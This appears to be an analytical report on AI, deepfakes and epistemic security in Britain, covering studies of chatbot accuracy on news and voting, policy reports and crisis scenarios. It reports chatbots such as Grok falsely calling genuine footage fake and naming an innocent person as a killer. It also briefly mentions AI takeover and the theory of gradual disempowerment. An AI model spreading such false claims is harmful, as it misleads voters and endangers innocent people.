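People are bad at spotting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of about 56 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing. For video it was 57 per cent. If someone with that accuracy on both real and fake videos watches 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake, they will correctly reject about 28 fakes and wrongly reject about 408 real videos. More than nine in ten of the videos they reject will be real. Advice to look hard at hands and shadows could therefore do more harm than good, and checking who published a video is probably a better use of time.

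Deepfakes may cause doubt more often than they deceive. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to some of their 2,005 British participants. It left people uncertain more often than it fooled them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. Stockwell found similar confusion among some internet users during the 2024 elections.

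Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most failed to recognise AI-made images, audio and video, including media they had made themselves. Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly labelled a genuine police video of a London protest as fake, and the false claim got two million views. The error created the same doubt about the video as a deliberate false denial would have.

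### Asking a chatbot

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major errors of accuracy, such as invented or outdated details. The 20 per cent figure is more relevant here, because a missing source doesn't necessarily leave anyone with a false belief. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, so they had an interest in the result. Newer models may also do better.

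Chatbots' answers about voting are easy to check, and a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) on a test of seven chatbots for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers, but the nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

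AI already has a large audience for election information. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 21 per cent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In a survey of voters by political consultants, reported by Xinhua, only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source of election information, but about two in five had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Many people therefore get answers from AI without choosing to consult it. Multiplying these shares by NPR's 14 per cent would not give the number of misled voters, because most of these people may never have asked about a deadline.

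Those summaries can also repeat false claims from fake videos. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video with links to Russia, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People who find such a video on an anonymous account have at least a hint that it may be false, but they lose that hint when they get the claim in a fluent answer from a familiar company's AI tool.

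In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the name "epistemia" to a condition in which plausible language replaces the work of judging evidence. Search engines used to return a list of documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot merges them into one answer. They describe well how people might come to judge sources less well, but they offer no data showing that this has happened.

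Error rates also mean little without knowing what people would have found otherwise. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned people to research political questions with a chatbot or ordinary internet search. Both groups learned about the same amount. This is evidence against general damage, at least when good sources exist. Good sources are often missing in the first hours of a crisis. Stockwell explains that a chatbot has to search the web for information about events more recent than its training, and may find little except rumours. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok wrongly identified old footage from an airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

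### Attention, closed communities and trust

AI has changed what some people read when they search. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March of that year. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 per cent of their visits when Google showed no AI summary, and in 8 per cent when it did. Part of the gap may be because summaries appear more often for simple questions. But the lower click rate is consistent with the mechanism that the British government's discussion paper predicted in 2023, and if newspapers lose readers they will have less money to check rumours. The supply of bad material has also grown. The Independent reports a count of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, though some may have no readers.

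Of the themes in this research, insular communities have been studied with the best experiments, and the results are the most mixed. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one for three months. The users saw more political and untrustworthy content but became neither more nor less polarised. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third and found no measurable change in their attitudes.

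Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason in a seven-week experiment on X. Switching the ranking system on moved users' opinions on some political questions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The system had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. Experiments that only switch a system off may therefore miss effects it has already had. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reduced this dislike by about two points on a 100-point scale by moving hostile political posts down people's feeds on X for ten days.

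Most of the fall in trust in news happened before text generators existed. In the Reuters Institute's yearly surveys, the share of British people who trusted most news fell from 51 per cent in 2015 to 28 per cent in 2020, during the arguments over leaving the European Union. It was 35 per cent in 2025. Across all the countries surveyed, the 2025 figure was 40 per cent, the same as in the two previous years. Only 7 per cent of people, and 15 per cent of those under 25, used a chatbot for news each week, so chatbots had not yet had much chance to affect the average. Trust is also an imperfect measure, because a society would be more secure if it trusted bad newspapers less.

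### The sceptical case

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and false information were overblown. The internet already held far more false content than anyone could read, and most people saw little of it. A small minority consumed most of it, because it suited their politics or their distrust of institutions. In their view, demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so adding to the supply would make little difference.

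They also argued that more convincing fakes would not help propagandists much, because crude edits and real photographs with false captions already satisfied the people who wanted misinformation. They saw little evidence that tailoring messages to each reader makes them more persuasive, and said a propagandist would still have to get people to look at them.

Later evidence mostly supports this view. AI's share of catalogued falsehoods was small in 2024, and in Hackenburg's experiments, tailoring messages made them very little more persuasive. Microsoft's analysts reported in August 2024 that many influence operators had gone back to simple edits and false labels, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Simon and Altay extended the argument in *Don't Panic Yet*, warning that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust and satisfaction with democracy. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and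 elections* summarises the argument and also stresses how hard mass persuasion is.

Demand isn't always fixed, however. On the evening of 29 July 2024, many people who had never looked for far-right content wanted to know who had killed the children in Southport. Reliable sources could not tell them, so the supply of false answers mattered more than usual. A chatbot can also give a false answer to someone who asked a factual question, as happened in Texas.

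Averages can also hide a crisis. Britain has about 54 million adults. If a rumour moved one in 10,000 of them to violence, 5,400 people would riot, enough for disorder in several towns. A survey of 2,000 adults would probably include none of them, and its results would correctly show no effect on average opinion.

Slow change is just as hard to detect. Suppose 40 per cent of people trust the news and AI lowers that share by half a percentage point a year. Two surveys of 2,000 people each can reliably detect only differences of more than about four points, so the decline could continue for eight years before the surveys picked it up. Detecting the first year's change would take about 150,000 people in each survey.

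Sceptics can fairly reply that if a harm is invisible in averages and too slow for surveys, one could claim it about anything and no evidence would count against it. Those who expect slow damage should therefore say where it would show first. Possible early signs include falling visits to news sites and a liar's dividend that starts to work against video. There is already some evidence of change in visits to news sites, but none yet that the liar's dividend works against video.

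### Effort, exposure and effect

CREST concluded that no adequate method exists for estimating the effects of foreign influence operations on Britain. Each of the three stages of estimation has its own difficulty.

Russian operators look for grievances that already exist in a country and amplify them, so their posts are hard to attribute and hard to distinguish from those of angry citizens. CREST's researchers think the operators probably believe that their work has an impact. That belief would explain why they continue whether or not it does, so their persistence isn't evidence of success.

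The figures for Southport show how hard it is to measure exposure. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X in 12 days. It also reports that people saw the false name 420,000 times across social media, with a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion. But ISD found that one post containing the name had 1.4 million views by 31 July, so 420,000 can't be the total number of views. It may be the number of posts. The 1.7 billion is about 25 times the population of Britain because it adds up the followers of every account that used the name, whether or not they saw it. Some of these totals may also include views by bots.

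Effect is the hardest stage to measure because researchers can't observe what would have happened in Britain without the rumour. CREST distinguishes acute effects, which follow an event, from chronic ones, which build up over years of repeated messages and are especially difficult to capture. It warns that figures for reach and engagement come from marketing and can lead a government to overestimate or underestimate an operation. Its researchers suggest scoring operations on several common dimensions, including how far they spread and whether anything happened offline. The scores would help officials decide which operation to respond to first, but wouldn't measure how many people had changed their minds.

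Better data would at least help researchers measure exposure. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track posts, and X now charges high prices for data that used to be free. A British law passed in 2025 lets ministers require platforms to give researchers access to data.

### What AI has done for accuracy

Fact-checkers have used AI since at least the 2024 British election, when they used software to sort politicians' claims so they could check the most urgent first. After the Southport attack, a system called SMART mapped how quickly false stories spread and where they were concentrated. Officials could use such a map to decide where to send accurate information. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that candidates in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI-generated audio and video to deliver their own messages. CIVICUS reports that in one set of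 AI incidents involving parties and candidates, 38 per cent were beneficial.

Like the evidence of harm, these mostly measure effort, so they call for the same caution. Sorting claims faster doesn't mean that more readers end up believing the truth. In Costello's experiments, a chatbot did reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but the participants were volunteers who had agreed to talk to it, and people about to join a riot are unlikely to look for a correction first.

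General assistants may do more good than specialised tools, because people already use them for other things. In the Brennan Center's tests, popular chatbots consistently disputed false stories about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Someone using an assistant to plan a trip to the polling station might ask about such a story and get a correction they weren't looking for. But these falsehoods were old and well documented, and the same assistants are much less reliable about breaking news.

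## New work on epistemic security, 2024 to 2026

When British researchers returned to epistemic security in 2025, a central concern was the first hours of a crisis, when newspapers and chatbots both have little reliable information. By then, a largely separate group of catastrophic risk researchers had begun writing about slower damage to human judgement.

### The information supply chain

The think tank Demos brought the term back into British policy with *Epistemic security 2029*, published in February 2025. The year in the title is the latest in which Britain can hold its next general election. Demos wanted the government to secure an "information supply chain", which runs from the people who produce information, such as reporters and scientists, through the companies that carry it, to the people who use it. It named four weaknesses in Britain's chain: the mass digitisation of communication,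 weakened news organisations, foreign influence and gaps in regulation.

The paper's five recommendations were mostly about getting the government organised. Ministers should commission a new analysis of the threats, make clear who is responsible for dealing with them, update regulation and use media policy to support domestic news. They should also protect elections, for example by setting up a way to call out suspected foreign influence, shielding candidates from intimidation and limiting political advertising.

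The supply chain metaphor works well for shortages. A town whose newspaper has closed lacks a supplier, and somebody can pay for a new one. The metaphor works less well for distrust. Many people in Kano rejected accurate test results because of who had sent them. But it draws attention to things a government can fund or regulate, such as newsrooms, platforms and data centres.

Demos also set up the Epistemic Security Network for joint work on the problem. Hannah Perry led its launch in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Hannah Perry*. That October, Demos published *Verification, Deliberation, Accountability* (Higgins and Martin, 2025). Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and Martin, an academic, argued that democracy works only when people can see verification, deliberation and accountability happening and trust all three.

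Eighteen months after the first paper, Perry, Moores and Devine (2026) judged that Britain's information environment was becoming more vulnerable. They asked the next government to confront "unaccountable corporate power and foreign dependencies". This goes further than the five headings of 2025. In November 2026, Demos' *Fill the Void* (2026) applied the idea to particular places and argued that failing local information supply chains had fuelled clashes over asylum housing.

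### Four imagined crises

In September 2025, Demos and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) gathered 30 experts from industry, universities and government. The group used systems mapping to work out how information failures could start a crisis or make one worse. The resulting report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, came out in January 2026.

One of its four scenarios is a bank run. In another, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes are used to blame a minority community, which leads to revenge attacks. In the third, AI helps break down the legal system because courts can no longer rely on digital records or verify evidence. In the last, a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services in Britain.

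The last scenario stretches the idea of epistemic security. If a foreign company switches off a hospital's computers, the staff may know exactly what has happened and still be unable to treat anyone. The idea fits better when the company also controls a tool people use to find things out, such as a search engine or a messaging app.

When the experts added possible remedies to their maps, seven areas came up in all four scenarios, as Seger explains:

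1. local and regional news
2. media and information literacy
3. provenance, meaning ways to verify where content and data came from
4. cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
5. management of AI risks
6. crisis protocols for online platforms
7. preparation by government and regulators

Most of these areas are so broad that almost any crisis would involve them, so their recurrence is weaker evidence than it seems. Their importance also varies by crisis, since media literacy lessons would do little for a hospital without computers. The experts might have learned more by dividing an imaginary budget among the seven areas, because they would have had to say which mattered most in each crisis.

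Provenance technology lets a camera or a publisher attach a digital signature to a video, so that software can detect whether anyone has altered the file since. This helps a viewer confirm that a clip came from the BBC, though not that what it shows is true. It helps less with an unsigned clip, since most genuine videos are unsigned too, and it does nothing about a rumour that a friend types into a message. Henry Ajder, one of the report's six authors, also advises the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes this technology.

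At an event recorded in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *AI and the Future of Knowledge*, Seger said that "death by a thousand cuts will require a thousand bandages". This is in slight tension with the 2020 report's warning against narrow fixes. The seven areas partly address that tension, since each is meant to help in many crises.

### A bank run, step by step

The imagined bank run begins with hostile states spending months spreading exaggerated but believable stories about British financial institutions. As precedent for this step, Seger points generally to the already persistent foreign information operations against Britain.

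Thieves then take small sums from real accounts, and the hostile campaign presents the thefts as proof of a cover-up. Criminals did steal about £2.26 million from Tesco Bank accounts in November 2016, but the bank refunded its customers and there was no run. The more important step in the scenario is therefore the later one, in which people stop believing official reassurances. Seger notes that only 43 per cent of Britons consider the government trustworthy.

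Next, panic spreads through social media and private messages, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures. This step has much closer precedents. In May 2019 a WhatsApp message claimed that Metro Bank was "facing a lot of financial difficulties and may be shut down". Customers queued at branches to withdraw cash and empty their safety deposit boxes, according to *Banks grapple with social media risk*. The bank was solvent and denied the rumour on Twitter, but its falling share price made the rumour easier to believe. In a separate case, one person put £76,000 into a non-existent fund after seeing a deepfake video of Martin Lewis, a well-known British consumer adviser. That was fraud for profit, and nobody has yet used such a deepfake to start a bank run.

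The banks' computer systems then fail because so many people are trying to move money at once. Finally, one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as confirmation that the system is collapsing. Both steps happened in September 2007. The BBC reported that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. Customers queued outside its branches the next day, and its website failed under the load.

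Each step therefore has at least a partial precedent, but the precedents come from different crises. They also show that a bank run can happen without the whole sequence. The run on Northern Rock involved no hostile state, stolen money or deepfakes, and the report that frightened people was accurate. The Metro Bank rumour spread with nothing more than a plain text message, so eliminating deepfakes would not protect a country from either kind of event.

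The government ended the Northern Rock run by guaranteeing the bank's deposits. The standing insurance scheme then covered only the first £2,000 in full, so customers with more had good reason to withdraw their money. Since December 2025 the scheme has covered up to £120,000 per person at each bank. This should make a run by ordinary savers less likely, but it only reassures people who know about the scheme and trust it. It also doesn't help someone who can't buy food because a banking app is down. A useful drill would test whether customers understand the scheme, as well as whether they can spot a fake video.

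### How the new report differs from the old one

| | 2020 report | January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | CSER, the Alan Turing Institute and Dstl | Demos and CETaS, at the Alan Turing Institute |
| Scenarios | Health crisis, economic collapse, state fake news campaign, character assassination, ethnic cleansing, "epistemic babble" | Bank run, chemical attack blamed on a minority, breakdown of the legal system, foreign control of infrastructure |
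| Role of AI | Mostly recommendation systems and software that handles language, which make sources harder to judge | Deepfakes, cyberattacks and corrupted records, with AI risk management as an area for action |
| Recommendations | Seven, including penalties for deliberate falsehoods, help with judging sources, monitoring, mapping and expert networks | Seven areas, including local news, provenance, cybersecurity and platform protocols |

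Only Seger helped write both reports. According to distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), the new report refers back to the group's scenario work and dates it to 2018. The health scenario from that year included an extra burden on health services and speculation about where a disease had come from. This supports the claim that the Cambridge group imagined a pandemic before Covid-19, although the date comes from the project itself.

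None of the seven new areas covers the 2020 ideas of punishing people who spread falsehoods, fining careless news organisations or certifying responsible publishers. Leaving these out avoids some of the disputes over who decides what is true. Provenance, for instance, establishes only who made a recording, whereas a certificate would have endorsed the publisher as careful. The 2026 areas also focus more on physical and commercial infrastructure, and on local news, which needs funding.

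Britain has carried out parts of the 2020 advice. The Online Safety Act punishes some deliberate falsehoods, but no law fines newspapers for skipping fact-checks. Government Communications' guidance for officials, *RESIST 3*, makes them assess their own side's vulnerabilities before responding to a threat, much as the 2020 report did. The Epistemic Security Network and the 2025 workshops provide some of the expert contacts and mapping that the Cambridge group wanted, though Demos, not the government, organised them.

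Coordination was still poor. At least six government departments and agencies worked on foreign information manipulation but understood the problem differently, according to CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*. It is unclear whether the 2020 report influenced any of the progress, since officials had other reasons to act, including the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

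### The call for a crisis plan

In February 2026 CETaS asked the UK government for a crisis response strategy specifically for AI. Its report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, drew on existing research, interviews with 25 experts and a simulated security incident. According to Horton's *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026), the report identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role.

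Stockwell describes how AI affects the making, spreading and reading of false content. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake that seemed to show a survivor faking his injuries, and it got more than ten million views. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, amateur detectives ran the FBI's blurry pictures of the suspect through image-sharpening software. The software invented details, in some cases changing the man's face and shirt. Grok then named an innocent person as the killer.

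The 15 cases show that this happens in many kinds of crisis, but not how often, because the researchers don't report how many crises passed without it. The cases also don't show how much worse AI made each crisis. The sharpened pictures, for example, clearly endanger anyone who resembles them, but internet users' wrong guesses from blurry photographs endangered people long before such software existed.

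CETaS wanted the government to decide in advance which warning signs to monitor and how severe a threat must be before officials escalate it. It also wanted agreed ways to share data with AI companies. It recommended that chatbots show prominent warnings when someone asks about an unfolding event. It called on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, to create channels for sharing information about threats, and on Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine how people make money from AI-enabled disinformation.

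Setting thresholds for an emergency in advance saves time and gives officials less freedom to declare one because a story is embarrassing. But in the first hours officials can measure only how widely a claim has spread, and a widely shared claim may be harmless or true. Someone will still have to judge what people are likely to do about it.

It isn't clear whether ministers replied to the call directly. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, answered a question about young voters and AI-generated content. He acknowledged "potential challenges" for the online information environment and referred to the Online Safety Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2026). The next month, members of Parliament questioned him in person for the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). In March the committee had recommended a national centre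 against foreign disinformation, and the government had only partly agreed.

After riots in Belfast and Southampton that summer, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science and technology department and gave the culture department responsibility for "information resilience". *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence think tank RUSI, welcomed the move. The old department had tried to attract investment from technology companies while also policing them and, according to the paper, had often put investment first.

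On 22 September 2026 Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would create a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. Members of the Foreign Affairs Committee were delighted (Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). In *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026), the security scholar Joe Devanny pointed out that a new centre could mean anything from a new name for existing work to a real change of approach. Nobody had explained what "disrupt" would mean or what powers the centre would have. Its scope was still undecided in October, according to *It's the Networks, Stupid* (Pryce, 2026).

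The centre could take on some of what CETaS asked for, such as monitoring and sharing data with companies, but it is meant to counter hostile states. Andy Pryce argues that it should leave out genuine speech and manipulation by people in Britain. That would strongly protect free speech but leave a gap, because the false name that circulated after the Southport attack spread mainly among ordinary users while the police could say little. The RUSI article, which Pryce co-wrote, quotes a government-commissioned review that calls the division between domestic and foreign work "almost completely irrelevant in dealing with this problem". Investigators often can't tell at first whether an operation is foreign or domestic, so a centre limited to foreign threats will have to start some inquiries before it knows whether they fall within its remit.

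Opponents objected to the whole idea of the centre, which Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform party, called a "Ministry of Truth" within hours. According to *Misinformation, not an issue, not increasing, and no influence*, a critical summary by the Counter Disinformation Project (2026), a Free Speech Union report published in November argued that misinformation had not increased and did not affect public opinion. Evidence from recent elections gives some support to the claim about average opinion, but less to doing nothing about emergencies, where a few thousand people are enough to cause a riot.

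That month the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found Britain underprepared for several emergencies happening at once. The peers said existing plans mostly dealt with single emergencies, such as a power cut or a cyberattack. Those plans leave out cases like the bank-run scenario, in which a cyberattack, a rumour and a computer failure make one another worse.

### Harms that accumulate

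In January 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh published *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken a society until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

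Epistemic damage is one item on that list, but it also affects how well people repair the others. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a society each year, and the society repairs half of its existing damage annually. The total settles at 20, where each year's repairs equal the new damage. If people become so divided about what is wrong that they repair only a fifth each year, the total rises towards 50, even though AI still does 10 units of damage a year. A society that would collapse at 40 would reach that level in the fifth year.

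This is a reason to study the harms together, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggested in 2022. But the result depends on the repair rate falling and staying low. Societies sometimes respond to visible damage by repairing it faster, as governments did with bank regulation after 2008. Nobody has measured a repair rate for a whole society. Kasirzadeh's argument shows that an accumulative catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is.

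*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, describes a slow catastrophe that could happen without a final shock and without any AI system planning it or seizing power. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions may keep running smoothly while responding less and less to what humans want.

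The part about culture bears most directly on shared belief. Until recently, an idea could spread only if people chose to repeat it, and an idea that quickly ruined its believers tended to die out. If AI systems write, select and summarise most of what circulates, an idea can spread because those systems keep selecting and repeating it, even if it harms the people who believe it. People would also rely on AI-made information to decide how much more to hand over to AI, so they might not notice the loss in time to reverse it.

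However, human minds have never been a very good filter. The rumours about the polio vaccine spread from person to person and left children paralysed. People could also use AI advisers to defend their own interests, and voters could insist that humans keep making certain decisions. The argument holds only if competition overrides these choices, for example because a country that keeps slow human officials falls behind one that doesn't. This is a serious possibility, but the competitive pressure probably differs greatly between a stock exchange and a village council.

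In *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, Hallgren (2026) looks for recurring patterns in such failures. One is "synchronization collapse", in which sources that look diverse are secretly linked. For example, three news assistants from different companies might run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Another is "latent capture", in which someone gains control through infrastructure rather than content. The Demos scenario about a foreign technology superpower describes much the same danger, although the two groups approached it differently.

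### AI that helps people reason

Other researchers hope that AI can improve people's judgement before the worst dangers arrive. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published in 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for speeding up the development of particular applications, such as tools for forecasting and for reaching agreements. The reasoning is that careful thought takes time and effort, so people skip much of it. If AI makes checking a source or testing an argument almost effortless, they may do more of it. This would help most if it happened early, while people are still deciding how to handle more powerful systems.

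In a Google DeepMind experiment published in *Science* in October 2024, small groups of British people wrote down their views on political questions, and a model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. The group criticised the draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

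However, people can agree on something false. On a question such as how to fund childcare, a statement that everyone accepts may be the best available answer. But in Kano, both sides might have accepted a statement that the vaccine was possibly unsafe, which was false. A tool for crises would need to show people evidence they could check, as well as find a statement they could all accept.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) deals with AI systems that people rely on for knowledge. These systems search for information, choose what matters and combine it into advice. The paper warns that poorly designed ones could erode people's skills and let shared knowledge drift away from human standards. It recommends systems whose claims others can test, records of where information came from, and protected settings where people keep practising judgement without AI.

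The loss of skill could cancel out gains in accuracy. In an invented example, an assistant is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its users catch half the errors, so they believe a false answer 2.5 per cent of the time. A better version is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, but its users have stopped checking and catch a tenth of the errors, so they believe a false answer 2.7 per cent of the time. A large enough improvement in the assistant would outweigh the lost skill, but a test of the assistant alone would measure only the improvement.

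### What the two groups share and could test

The two revivals have few people in common. The clearest link is Seger, who presented the threshold argument to catastrophe researchers in 2023 but by 2026 was writing mainly about Britain's readiness for crises. None of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* worked on either British report. It is unclear whether the groups share funders. The Future of Life Foundation supported people building AI tools for reasoning in 2025. Its sister institute had funded AI:FAR in Cambridge, which connects the foundation to the older British work rather than the new.

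Both groups think about connected systems and use scenarios. The British researchers write theirs with bankers or officials in mind and end with recommendations for a government. The catastrophe researchers mostly write theirs alone, to show how a general mechanism might play out.

British policy researchers are better placed to test remedies. During a drill, they could ask a bank to send a correction to only some customers, then compare how many in each group say they would withdraw their money. Demos has already studied how well Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, worked during the riots. Local news would also be a good subject. If a fund could afford reporters for only half the towns that applied, it could choose the towns by lottery and later compare how many people in each group believed a false local rumour. None of these tests would detect a change that affects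 every town equally over twenty years.

The catastrophe researchers could measure some of those changes directly. Suppose two assistants each get 5 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same question only 0.25 per cent of the time. If the figure is actually 3 per cent, the public has much less variety than it seems to have. Every year, researchers could repeat this test and also test how well people judge claims with their assistant switched off. They could also track how much online reading and writing is done by machines, which would show whether the conditions for gradual disempowerment are appearing. Bank drills can't provide these measurements, which in turn wouldn't help a bank decide what to tell its customers on the first morning of a run.
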